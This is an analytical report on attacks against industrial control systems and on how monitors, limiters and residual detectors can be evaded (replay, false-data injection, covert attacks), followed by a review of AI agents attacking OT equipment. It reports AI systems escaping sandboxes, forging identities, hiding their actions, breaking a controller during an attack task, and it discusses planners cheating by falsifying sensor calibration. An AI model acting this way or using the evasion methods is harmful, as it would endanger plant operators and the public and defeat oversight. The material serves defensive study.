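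After the repeated failures, the company called in cybersecurity specialists, who found the intruders and the malware. The refinery was down for several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022). The intruders later got into a file server and looked for records of how the plant had responded.

The plant escaped partly because of good design and partly because its attackers made mistakes. Jeffries and colleagues say the controllers shut down when their code failed validation. A controller that stops the process when its program looks wrong can expose an attacker's programming error. Jeffries and colleagues add that researchers have since confirmed Triton's capability in test environments, so a version without the bugs might have stayed on the controllers unnoticed until the plant needed them.

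FireEye's researchers concluded that the attackers wanted more than a shutdown. In a passage quoted by TechTarget, they reasoned that the attackers could have stopped the plant with a simple halt command but instead tried several times to install working control logic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the malware was designed to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal. FireEye's argument is persuasive because the attackers came back after the first shutdown with a better version of the malware. The department's release notes that an indictment is only an allegation, and none of these accounts reports a trial.

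Even if Triton had worked, a disaster would also have required the process to become dangerous, through an accident or a second attack, and any remaining safeguards to fail. samvartaka lists blast dampers, enclosures, alarms and parts designed to break before the machine does, and argues that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the particular plant to get past them all.

### How independent the second check was

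If each of two checks misses an error once in a hundred times, and the misses are independent, both miss the same error only once in ten thousand times. If there is also a one-in-a-hundred chance that a single intrusion corrupts both checks, a lone check exposed to that intrusion would miss the error about twice in a hundred times, and the pair about once. The second check then halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold. These invented figures show why a shared network can matter more than the quality of either check.

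| Case | Second check | What it shared with the system it checked | What could have stayed independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet's valve attack | Protection system for the centrifuges | The controller that supplied the operators' readings | Weighing the uranium on separate scales |
| fast16 | The same calculation on another computer | The local network, and often the same simulation software | A computer that had never joined the network |
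| Triton | Safety controllers with their own measurements | A network route through the engineering workstation | The key switch in its run position, and mechanical relief valves |

The second check at Natanz had little independence, because Stuxnet could take over the protection system and falsify the operators' readings by compromising a single controller. For users of the software that fast16 targeted, checking a result on a second computer on the same network would have protected mainly against hardware faults and typing errors. Running a different version of the software offered slightly more protection, because the malware did not falsify every version equally.

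The safety controllers at the Saudi plant were by design the most independent of these checks, and in normal running they probably were independent, since an ordinary controller could fail without affecting them. The weak point was the maintenance route, which the plant's engineers needed only occasionally but had left open. A safety review might have passed the plant if it checked only whether one broken part could disable both the ordinary and the safety controllers, and not whether one person at one workstation could.

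In June 2018 Schneider Electric released a new version of the controller's software that fixed the flaw Triton exploited. In March 2022 the FBI warned that plants were still using older versions.

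## What control theory proves about an attacker who knows the system

Physics limits what a false reading can hide. Water entering a tank raises its level, so a level sensor that shows no change contradicts any record of the inflow. Since about 2009, control theorists have worked out which attacks leave such a contradiction. Their results are theorems, so they apply to any attacker with the stated powers, whether a contractor, malware or an AI planner, as long as the plant behaves like the model.

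### A tank, a model and a residual

A water tank with a floor area of 2 square metres can illustrate most of the results. The water level starts at 2.0 metres, and the tank overflows at 3.0 metres. When the inlet valve opens, 0.02 cubic metres flow in every second, so the level rises 1 centimetre a second. A simple protective function, called a trip, closes the valve when the level reading reaches 2.8 metres. Closing takes 5 seconds. If the readings are accurate, the trip acts after 80 seconds and the water stops at 2.85 metres.

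Ahmed and Zhou derive the equation for such a tank from the conservation of mass, using the first stage of a water-treatment testbed. The level changes at a rate equal to the net inflow divided by the floor area. In steps of one second, this is a small case of the linear model that most of the research uses:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k)

Here k counts the time steps. The state x is the physical condition of the plant, here the water level in metres. The command u is the net inflow in cubic metres a second, and the measurement y is the sensor reading. Small random disturbances in the process are written w, and errors in the sensor are written v. A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how strongly a command changes it, and C how the sensor reads it. For the tank, A is 1 because the level stays the same when there is no net inflow, B is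 0.5 because the floor area is 2 square metres, and C is 1. In a larger plant, x, u and y are lists of numbers and A, B and C are matrices.

A detector runs this model alongside the plant and calculates the residual, the difference between the reading and the model's prediction:

r(k) = y(k) − C·x̂(k)

The symbol x̂ (x-hat) is the predicted state. After each reading, the detector moves its estimate towards the measurement by a fraction K of the residual, so that small modelling errors do not build up. The detector raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold, τ. Engineers set τ above the usual noise to avoid too many false alarms.

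Suppose τ is 3 centimetres and an intruder opens the valve without the controller recording it. With no inflow on record, the detector predicts a steady level. If K is 0.2, the residual grows from 1 centimetre to 1.8, 2.4, 2.95 and 3.4, and the alarm sounds in the fifth second. If K is 0.5, the alarm never sounds, because each correction raises the prediction enough to keep the residual from exceeding 2 centimetres.

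The residual shows whether the readings agree with the commands, not whether the commands are sensible. If an authorised planner orders the filling, the detector has a record of the order, so its model predicts the rise in water level, the sensor confirms it, and the residual stays near zero until the water spills over the edge. Only the trip prevents the overflow. Residual tests therefore defend against falsified signals, but a planner that sends harmful orders through the proper channel doesn't need to falsify any.

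### Ranking attackers by what they have

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) places attackers along three axes: knowledge of the plant's model, access to its data, and power to alter its signals. Knowledge corresponds to the first of the four powers in the pumping-station example. The power to alter signals covers both commanding the plant and changing what others see, because the mathematics treats both false commands and false readings as something added to a signal. The scheme has no axis for reprogramming the protection system.

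By their definition, an attack succeeds if it pushes the plant out of a set of safe states. The tank's safe states are all levels from empty to 3.0 metres. The attack is stealthy if the residual stays below the alarm threshold throughout.

| Attack | Knowledge of the plant | Data the attacker must read | Signals the attacker must alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking messages | None | None | Any channels within reach |
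| Replay | None for the recording itself | The sensors to be falsified | The same sensors, plus some way to disturb the process |
| Slow bias | The long-run effect of a constant error | None | Some commands or readings |
| Zero dynamics | An exact model | None | The commands |
| Covert | A good model | All commands and readings | All commands and readings |

Teixeira and colleagues tried the first four on a laboratory rig with four connected water tanks and only two sensors. Blocking nine in ten sensor messages had little effect on the water levels and caused no alarm. In the replay test, the attacker played back old readings from one sensor while draining an upper tank through a tap, and the tank ran empty without an alarm. But the attacker needed to know how the tanks were connected to ensure that the missing water would affect only the falsified sensor.

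The slow-bias attack gradually falsified one command and one reading. A tank overflowed after about two and a half minutes, again without an alarm. The zero-dynamics attack sent the pumps commands whose effects cancelled out at the sensors while the levels in the unmeasured tanks drifted. One tank was empty after 25 seconds. A pump then reached its output limit, the cancellation failed and the alarm sounded, too late to prevent the damage.

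In the tests, the slow-bias attack needed only a rough idea of the plant and access to two signals, so an attacker can manage without complete knowledge. The tests cannot show how often such attacks would succeed in a working plant, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold for illustration.

### Replay, and a secret signal that exposes it

If the intruder who opens the tank's valve also replays old readings of 2.0 metres, the trip never activates and the tank overflows after 100 seconds. A float switch at 2.8 metres, with its own wire to the valve, stops the water at 2.85 metres again, although every screen still shows 2.0. Because the switch measures the level independently, it works without a model or any information about the attack.

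Sinopoli, in the abstract for a *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares replay to burglars recording a security video and playing it back. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed the attack in 2009, and Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, restate their theorems. A recording of normal operation has the same statistics as normal operation, so the readings themselves give nothing away. Whether the residual does depends on the quantity

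M = (A + B·L)(1 − K·C)

where L is the rule by which the controller turns its estimate of the state into a command. If M makes errors shrink from step to step, the detector's prediction soon converges on the recording. From then on, the alarm sounds no more often than it would by chance. If M makes errors grow, detection becomes certain. Suppose the tank's controller reduces the inflow by 0.002 cubic metres a second for each centimetre the level is too high, which makes L equal to −0.2. With K at 0.2, M is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. That is below 1, so the replay goes undetected.

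Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is to add a small, secret random signal to each command, which later work calls a physical watermark. The real water level responds to the current signal, but a recording contains the response to an earlier one, so it no longer matches the model's prediction. If the controller secretly adds 0.004 cubic metres a second for five seconds, for example, the true level rises by an extra centimetre (0.004 × 5 ÷ 2 = 0.01 metres), and a replayed reading does not show that rise.

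The secret signal has a cost, because it disturbs the process it protects. Both the extra cost of control and the expected rise in the squared residual grow in proportion to Q, the variance of the signal. For a plant with one sensor, the average squared residual, scaled to equal 1 in normal running, becomes

1 + 2U/P, with U = B²·Q/(1 − M²)

where P is the normal variance of the residual. Suppose the tank's residual is typically 1 centimetre. A random flow of typically 0.01 cubic metres a second, half the filling rate, then roughly doubles the average. A flow half that size raises it by only about a quarter, so the detector would need many more readings to be sure.

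Later designs try to reduce this loss of control performance. In *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks* (2020), Ferrari and Teixeira mark the sensor readings instead of the commands, and a filter at the receiving end removes the mark. The mark changes over time, so an old recording carries an outdated one. According to Liu, Mo and Johansson, this kind of scheme does not degrade control when there is no attack. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe a "moving target", in which the defender keeps changing the system's dynamics so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

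All these methods depend on a secret, which is hard to keep from a suspect inside the system. A planner that can read the final commands can see the random signal in them. The device that adds the signal would have to sit below the planner and store its records where the planner can't access them.

### Two sensors that agree on a false level

A second sensor seems an obvious way to catch a false reading. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, worked out when extra sensors fail to help. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from many meters at once, using the model

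z = H·x + e

where z is the list of readings, x the state, e the meter errors, and H a matrix that describes how each reading depends on the state. Software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then checks whether the size of the residual, ‖z − H·x̂‖, exceeds the threshold.

With two level sensors on the tank, H is a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings. If the true level is 2.0 metres and an attacker lowers one reading by 0.5 metres, the sensors read 1.5 and 2.0. The estimate is 1.75, and each reading differs from it by 0.25 metres, far more than noise would explain. If the attacker lowers both readings by 0.5 metres, the estimate is 1.5 and both readings match it exactly, so the residual is zero. The tank will overflow when both sensors read 2.5 metres, well below the trip level.

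The general result is that false data, a, leave the residual unchanged whenever a = H·c, where c is the error the attacker wants in the estimate. The proof takes one line, because the estimate moves by c when the readings move by H·c:

(z + a) − H·(x̂ + c) = (z − H·x̂) + (a − H·c) = z − H·x̂

In the tank, c is −0.5 and a is −0.5 for each sensor. The attacker can make c as large as they want without changing the residual.

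Liu, Ning and Reiter tested the idea in simulations of standard grid models, using a simplified, linear description of power flow. In the largest model, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to falsify only 10 to produce a particular error in one part of the estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the requirements are demanding, since the attacker must know H and control the right meters. An outsider might have to break into a control centre to get H, but an engineer or a planner might need it for normal work.

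In the same equation, if the attacker cannot alter one of the tank's two sensors, that sensor's entry in a must be zero. Then c must be zero too, so no false level can pass the test. In a grid, one protected meter covers only the part of the state it measures, and operators have to choose which meters to protect.

### What no monitor can detect

The two-sensor test looks at a single moment. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) calls this kind of test a static monitor and compares it with a dynamic monitor, which also uses the plant's behaviour over time. If the readings from both tank sensors dropped by half a metre within a second, a static monitor would not raise an alarm, but a dynamic monitor would, because the water cannot fall that fast. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to keep the false readings physically plausible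 at every moment.

Some attacks cannot be detected from a plant's readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attack is undetectable exactly when some normal run of the plant would have produced the same readings. A better algorithm cannot help, because it would receive identical data in both cases. For a linear plant, they give a condition that engineers can check. Undetectable attacks exist when the attacker's channels allow a pattern of inputs that changes the plant's state but has no net effect on the readings.

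An attacker who controls only the tank's valve has no such pattern, because the sensor registers any change in level. An attacker who also controls the sensor can add 0.02 cubic metres a second to the inflow and lower the reading by a further 1 centimetre each second. The control engineer Roy Smith showed how to do this for linear plants in general in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (2011). The attacker's software adds its own commands, uses a model to predict their effect, and removes that effect from the measurements. It leaves all other effects in place, so the readings still respond correctly to leaks, disturbances and the operators' commands.

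Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals. The attacker lowered the water in the first canal by 10 centimetres while its reading stayed at the level the operators wanted. The most visible trace was a ten-minute deviation of 3 centimetres in the second canal's reading when the attack began. Smith judged this deviation too small to notice among ordinary noise and changes in flow.

A covert attack requires only a model of the plant. Smith derives the attack from that model without using the controller's design, so Teixeira and colleagues overstate the minimum when they say the attacker needs full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector. The model does not have to be perfect. An attacker who thinks the tank's floor area is 2.2 square metres subtracts slightly too little from the reading, which then rises by about a millimetre a second. With K at 0.2, this leaves a residual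 of less than half a centimetre, far below the 3-centimetre threshold.

A secret random signal doesn't expose a covert attack, because the water responds to the signal and the attacker's software passes that response on. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove more generally that adding a test signal, even one the attacker doesn't know, never makes an undetectable attack detectable. They conclude that replay is not the worst case. Replay is still worth defending against, since Stuxnet's valve attack used it.

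Detecting an attack is also easier than identifying which channels it has corrupted. With two sensors on the tank, one false reading causes an alarm, but the operator cannot tell whether the water is at 1.5 metres or 2.0. With a third sensor, the operator could tell. Another of their theorems gives the general rule that an attack on k channels can escape identification exactly when an attack on at most 2k channels can escape detection.

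The theorems assume a linear plant and, in the worst case, an attacker who knows its entire state. Real attackers know less, and pumps can reach their limits, as happened in the four-tank experiment. But the basic definition ignores noise. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that an attacker can also hide a detectable signal by making it resemble ordinary noise, so a plant that passes their test is not necessarily safe.

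They also argue that authentication and encryption cannot stop authorised insiders, and give Maroochy as the example. Maroochy is a poor example, because Boden's authority had ended, but the argument is sound. A measurement that the attacker cannot alter, such as a dipstick reading from the tank, defeats a covert attack.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Detection is useful only if someone can still act on it, and the Simplex architecture, which predates Stuxnet, automates the response. A complex controller runs the plant in normal conditions. It performs well, but engineers cannot prove it is safe, so they add a simple safety controller whose behaviour they can verify. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to the safety controller when the state comes close to a safety limit. Engineers have used the design in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft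 electronics.

Early versions of Simplex ran all three parts as software on one computer, so an intruder who took over the operating system could have disabled the protection. A later version moved the decision module and the safety controller to separate hardware. In response to Stuxnet, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) built on that version in *S3A*. Their secure Simplex also monitors how long the complex controller's program takes to run. Control programs are usually short and regular, so the monitor can detect added code by the extra time it takes.

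They tested it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised cart has to keep upright. The control program normally took about 5 microseconds per cycle. When they inserted a loop of extra instructions to imitate malware, the hardware could detect the change within 5.7 microseconds. Without the timing check, they sent the motor the voltage that would topple the rod fastest, and the decision module took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to notice. (Their table gives a tenth of that, but five cycles at 50 a second take 100 milliseconds.)

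The timing check would probably help little with an AI planner. Mohan and colleagues warn that it needs a program whose running time hardly varies, and a language model's running time depends on what it reads and writes. A planner could also choose a harmful setpoint without any change to its code. The other half of the design applies much better, because the decision module evaluates the state of the plant regardless of why a command was sent.

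### When a limit on commands protects against any planner

A short proof captures the reasoning behind Simplex. Let S be the set of safe states, and R the smaller set of states from which the safety controller can always keep the plant inside S. A limiter passes a command only if the model predicts that the next state will be in R for every disturbance in the expected range. Otherwise the safety controller takes over, so a plant that starts in R never leaves S.

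For the tank, R ends just below 2.95 metres, because the water rises another 5 centimetres while the valve closes. The proof uses no facts about the planner's aims, skill or knowledge, so it holds for a mistaken planner, a hijacked one and one with hostile aims of its own. It does depend on four assumptions.

The limiter needs true measurements. If it received replayed readings, it would register the tank level as 2.0 metres until the tank overflowed, and every command would look safe.

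It also needs a correct model. If the inlet pipe can deliver 0.1 cubic metres a second instead of 0.02, the level rises 25 centimetres while the valve closes, so a trip at 2.8 metres lets the water reach the rim. The simulator that Vyas and colleagues used to check their LLM planner must also be correct, and so must the learned model in *Neuro-Agentic Control*. Learned models are usually harder to verify.

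The limiter itself must be unaltered. Someone who raises the trip from 2.8 to 3.2 metres has disabled it without touching the valve or the sensor. Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, studied this kind of deception using game theory in which the players can have different beliefs about the game. In their examples, misleading a controller about its limits could do more damage than misleading it about its objective, and the attacker did not have to change the plant. The limits therefore need as much protection as the readings, and should preferably be stored in a device that the planner cannot write to.

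Finally, the harm must show up as crossing a limit, which wear does not do. Suppose the tank's valve lasts for 100,000 openings, or almost three years at its normal rate of four an hour. If a planner keeps filling the tank for 30 seconds and then draining it for 30, the valve opens 1,440 times a day and wears out in about ten weeks. The level never reaches 2.4 metres, the readings are true, the model is correct, the limiter is intact and the residual is near zero.

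Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that Simplex protects only against conditions that engineers have identified in advance as unsafe. They give the example of Stuxnet, whose speed changes would have reached the motors unless the decision module was monitoring for them.

Engineers can limit some kinds of wear by tracking them in the state x. If x includes the number of valve openings in the past hour, the limiter can block a seventh, and the valve then lasts nearly two years even under the worst planner. The count has to come from a counter that the planner cannot reset. Such a limit covers only the wear that someone foresaw, and a planner that knows the equipment well could shift the strain to a part whose use nobody counts, such as the pump that drains the tank.

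## Tests of AI agents on industrial equipment, and of how they behave with access

An AI planner could wear out an unmonitored pump only if it knew the plant in detail and had some reason to use that knowledge against the people who run it. Tests of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, usually cover only one of these conditions. In tests on industrial equipment, someone orders the agent to attack, so the results show what it can do but not what it would choose to do. Tests of whether agents keep to their instructions mostly use software tasks instead of industrial equipment.

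### Learning an unfamiliar system

In October 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of a test in which AI agents attacked industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They didn't know the systems beforehand, but they adapted when blocked and then moved physical equipment.

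Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, applies the same figure to both the break-in and the manipulation of equipment. Townsend's version is more specific and probably right. If so, a defender has those 16 minutes as warning before the AI manipulates any equipment. At the pumping station described earlier, the well would take another twelve and a half minutes to overflow after the pump failed to start.

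If the eight scenarios count as independent trials, a perfect score is still compatible with agents failing at up to three in ten similar tasks. An isolated laboratory is also easier to attack than a plant where staff watch the network and the equipment is a mix bought over several decades. The attackers in Ukraine spent months inside the power companies' networks, but they had to stay hidden throughout, so the two durations are hard to compare.

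Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. It offers industrial security assessments and runs three laboratories for this kind of work, according to its *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. It also promotes Vellox Labs Guile as a defence against autonomous attackers. This does not make the result wrong, but the result would be more convincing if a laboratory with no commercial interest repeated it.

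An earlier Booz Allen test, on office networks, suggests that the agents' success may have depended partly on the software around the model. The company ranked 18 models by how far they got through a break-in. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80 and was the only model to take over the network without starting from a stolen password. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13, but the ranking no longer meant much once Booz Allen gave Sonnet 5 extra software. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) therefore argues for assessing the whole system: the model, the software around it, its tools and how freely it may act.

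That argument also applies to planners. A plant that installs a planner also gives it a database, a simulator and a connection to the controllers. With these tools, a modest model could be much more capable than its score on a general test suggests.

### How much the humans helped

A test from the summer of 2025 shows how much researchers can contribute to an agent's result. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate attacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant. The purpose was defensive, since a utility that can rerun an attack can check whether its repairs worked. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives PNNL's estimate that the work took three hours instead of several weeks.

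When a tool that PNNL's researchers had written for the agent failed, Claude switched to a different technique that was publicly known. This was useful initiative, but it involved a Windows security feature, not water treatment. Anthropic sells Claude and wrote this account, so it had reason to present the result favourably.

Forescout, a security company, published a more revealing test in September 2026. Its researchers could already run their own code on one WAGO programmable logic controller by exploiting a flaw they had found earlier. They asked Claude to adapt the attack to a similar WAGO model. Attackers had recently targeted controllers at American water utilities, energy companies and factories, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though not necessarily these models.

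The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could crash the second controller but not take control of it. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the whole effort took 8 hours 32 minutes and cost $535.74. The cost presumably excludes the researchers' own time. Once Claude had solved the last problem, it produced two working versions in 12 minutes.

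Forescout's researchers had to steer Claude away from several false leads. Daniel dos Santos, the company's head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude needed help "to focus on what to exploit and how". ITPro describes the work as interactive sessions with a researcher, who could easily help, so it is hard to tell how far Claude would have got alone. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also notes that the attack required significant human guidance.

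These difficulties are weak evidence of a lasting limit. Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Can’t Hack It—Yet* (2025) reported that the same company had tried more than 50 models on similar work in 2025 and concluded that AI hacking was not yet a threat. Opus 4.6 was also not the strongest model available a year later, since Booz Allen's ranking already included Opus 4.8 and Mythos.

Safeguards may also have affected the result. Forescout belongs to an Anthropic programme that relaxes some of Claude's restrictions for verified defenders. If the researchers worked under that programme, Claude might have refused an ordinary user more often. But an attacker in Mexico had already got Claude to do a great deal.

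### AI in real attacks

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves metropolitan Monterrey. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and the industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 of them.

According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker was already inside the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to survey it. The attacker had not set out to reach industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of it. Within hours, Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the control systems, identified its function and singled it out as an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. None of the passwords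 worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

In one respect the case is better evidence than a laboratory test, because nobody had arranged the network to suit the agent or told it that a control system might be there. Claude supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked, but it failed to get past the first barrier it met, and Dragos thinks the AI contributed speed rather than new techniques. Dragos also concludes that plants need monitoring as well as barriers. That may well be right, though Dragos is a security company and has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

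In August 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and other US agencies warned in a joint advisory that attackers were using AI to target Siemens controllers in critical industries (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). Alex Goryachev wrote on his personal blog, a weak source, that the attackers used AI to help write their software and looked for controllers that were exposed to the internet and had default or weak passwords.

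Goryachev's list of targets includes the S7-300 and S7-400 families, which contain the controllers Stuxnet attacked. It also includes Siemens's safety controllers. If the list is accurate, these attackers were interested in the protection systems as well as the ordinary controls, as Triton's attackers were. In this case AI helped people write attack software, a smaller role than Claude had in Monterrey.

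Outsiders can do damage without knowing much about a plant. Cybersecurity Dive reports that suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked water and wastewater utilities in 12 American states in the summer of 2026. They changed passwords and temporarily prevented operators from monitoring their systems, and some utilities had to suspend the water supply briefly or deal with sewage floods. Security Affairs' *$536 and 8 Hours* reports that attackers have disrupted water utilities by abusing controllers exposed to the internet, without sophisticated attack code. Attacks on such targets are already easy, and AI mainly makes them faster.

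### Knowing the controller and knowing the process

In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Harry Thomas, who founded the industrial security firm Frenos, says that AI can give hackers knowledge they might once have had to get from an engineer. Several of the experts Alspach interviewed agree, and most of them work for companies that sell security products or services. The tests partly support Thomas. An engineer who knows a plant knows both how its equipment works and what will happen to the process if someone changes a setting.

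| Case | What the agent started with | What it showed it could work out |
|---|---|---|
| PNNL, 2025 | Tools written by researchers | A way around a Windows security feature |
| Monterrey, 2026 | Access to the office network | Which server led towards the control systems |
| Forescout, 2026 | A working attack on a similar controller | How to run code on the second controller, with help |
| Booz Allen, 2026 | A break-in at the edge of the network | A route to the control network and how to move equipment |

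Most of this is knowledge of computers and equipment. A controller's manual explains how to change a setpoint but not which setpoint will cause a sewage spill. Stuxnet's developers knew how many centrifuges were in each stage of a cascade and roughly what pressure would damage the rotors. The Booz Allen agents came closest to showing that kind of knowledge because they moved physical equipment, but doing so takes less understanding than choosing a movement that will do lasting harm.

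Models can also be wrong about an industrial system without showing any doubt. *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, by the security company Insane Cyber, gives the example of a model that receives unexplained data from the power equipment at a mine. The model may conclude that the data comes from an electrical substation and build a whole training exercise on that assumption. The post warns that one bad assumption near the start spoils every conclusion that depends on it. The example comes from a company blog and has no error rate, but the problem would hinder an attacker as much as an engineer.

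An intruder's agent has to work out how the plant runs, whereas a planner gets much of this knowledge from the plant's owner. The planner that Vyas and colleagues built, for example, had a database of plant knowledge. So even if agents are poor at working this out, that would give little reassurance about a planner whose operators have already told it.

### A ruined controller

After Claude had produced the two working versions, Forescout's researchers asked it to develop them into a more complete remote-control program. While exploring how the WAGO controller's memory was organised, Claude overwrote part of the permanent storage, and the device never worked again. According to Security Affairs, nobody had told Claude to break anything.

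Claude was following its instructions, so although the task was an attack, the damage was an honest mistake, like GPT-4o-mini's surplus pump, rather than disobedience. The case shows that an agent can cause permanent damage while trying to do something else. Here it damaged one laboratory controller used for experiments. An agent that explored a controller in the same way at a working plant could stop whatever the controller was running.

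Whether agents act against their instructions is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from elsewhere.

### Agents that exceed their authority

AI developers normally test risky abilities in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a model away from real systems. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* describes an escape in July 2026, which it calls the Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data). A model found previously unknown flaws, got out of its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Whatever its task, the testers could not have given it authority over that network, because it belonged to someone else.

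In *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data*, Tucker (2026) reported on a study in which agents with difficult missions forged identities, escaped from sandboxes and tried to hide what they had done.

In October 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and other agencies published voluntary guidance that urges AI developers to strengthen their sandboxes and prevent escapes. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed advice on the subject. The guidance concerns the sandboxes where developers test models. These are meant to keep a model away from real equipment, but a planner that runs a plant needs some connection to that equipment to work.

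### Cheating and sabotage

Single incidents show that a model can exceed its authority, but not how often models do so or why. One possible explanation is cheating, which generally means completing a task in a way that the person who set it would not accept. At the pumping station, an operator might ask a planner to keep the level reading below 2.0 metres. Instead of running the pump, a cheating planner with access to the sensor's calibration could make the sensor read low. It would not be aiming to flood the street, but it would have falsified the reading that warns the operators of a flood.

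A saboteur aims to cause harm, whereas a cheating agent aims to have its task count as finished and disregards some of the harm it causes on the way. The same obstacle could stop both, but only the saboteur has a reason to keep looking for ways to do damage once the reading looks right. A high rate of cheating is therefore better evidence that a planner might bypass a limit than that it would deliberately wreck a pump. CISA and its partners already list bypassing safety processes among the risks of using AI in plants.

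### From software tasks to plants

None of these results shows whether a model that cheats on software tasks would also cheat in a plant, but there are reasons to expect some connection. The same model would be making the decisions, and goals in a plant often conflict with limits, as when a production target is hard to meet without exceeding a maximum temperature. A model that treats the rules of a task as obstacles might treat an interlock the same way. The study Tucker reported suggests that difficult goals can bring out this behavior, and operators are most likely to want a planner's help when the process is difficult to run.

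There are also reasons to expect a planner in a plant to behave differently from an agent in a programming test. A planner that can only switch equipment on and off or change a setpoint has far fewer ways to cheat than an agent that can write and run any program. Physical results are also harder to fake, because falsifying a level reading does not change the water level. Engineers would usually state the safety limits explicitly, and a model might take a warning about an explosion more seriously than the rules of a programming exercise. However, a model might also recognise a test and behave better there than in the plant, in which case tests would understate the problem.

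If cheating did carry over, even a low rate would be worrying, because a planner has many more chances to cheat in a plant than in a test. For illustration, a planner that handled one task an hour and cheated on 1 per cent of them, independently each time, would have about a four in five chance of cheating at least once in a week (1 − 0.99^168 ≈ 0.82). Most of these cheats might be harmless, and a check on the planner's commands would block some.

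A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could put a planner in charge of a simulated pumping station and give it a target it cannot reach honestly, perhaps because a pump is too worn. They would also give it access to the alarm settings and sensor calibration, but instruct it not to change them. They could then record how often it changed them anyway and whether it told the operators. Repeating the test with a target the planner could reach honestly would show how much of the misconduct came from the pressure.

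Vyas and colleagues put language models in charge of a simulated process to test whether they could recover from faults. The models had no particular reason to deceive anyone, so the results show how competent they were but very little about how they would behave under pressure. Success at recovering from faults does not rule out cheating on a different task, just as a good safety record did not rule out sabotage by an experienced engineer.

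The incidents are no closer to the case of a planner that turns against its plant, because neither involved a plant's own planner sabotaging the process it ran. In Monterrey a human attacker directed the models, and in the Hugging Face incident the model came from a test environment. Dragos wrote that it was not seeing attackers use autonomous AI to break into and disrupt industrial systems, but that statement is about outside attackers and does not settle whether any plant's own planner has caused deliberate harm.

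A complete search that found no such case would still be only mildly reassuring. Official guidance still places language models mostly on the business network, so few planners may have been in a position to do harm. Sabotage can also look like an ordinary fault, as it did for weeks at Maroochy. Even an obvious attack may not reach court for years, as at Discovery Bay.

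## How far an AI planner resembles these attackers

With no known case to point to, the worry about an adversarial planner relies partly on comparison with earlier attackers. Set out in full, the argument from precedent runs like this:

1. People and programs in trusted positions have harmed plants, sometimes for weeks before anyone recognised an attack.
2. They could do so mainly because of what the position gave them: knowledge of the plant, commands that its equipment accepted, and influence over what others saw.
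3. A planner that runs a plant has a similar position.
4. A planner may come to send commands that work against its operators.

Therefore a planner could do comparable harm, and plant owners should prepare for it.

Maroochy and Stuxnet are evidence about past attackers, so they cannot show that an AI planner would ever turn against its operators. Evidence for that has to come from tests and incidents involving AI agents. The two cases support the conclusion that such harm is possible, but not that it is likely.

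There is some support beyond the famous cases for the idea that the position matters more than the attacker. KeAi Publishing's *How insider threats reshape cybersecurity risks in power grids*, from November 2026, summarises a study by researchers at two Michigan universities. In their model, insiders reach the most harmful states of a power grid in fewer steps than outsiders, and each step is more likely to succeed. For example, an outsider who had to pass five barriers, with an even chance at each, would succeed in one attempt in 32, while an insider who faced only two of them would succeed in one in four. The Michigan result also depends on assumed probabilities, because it comes from a simulation.

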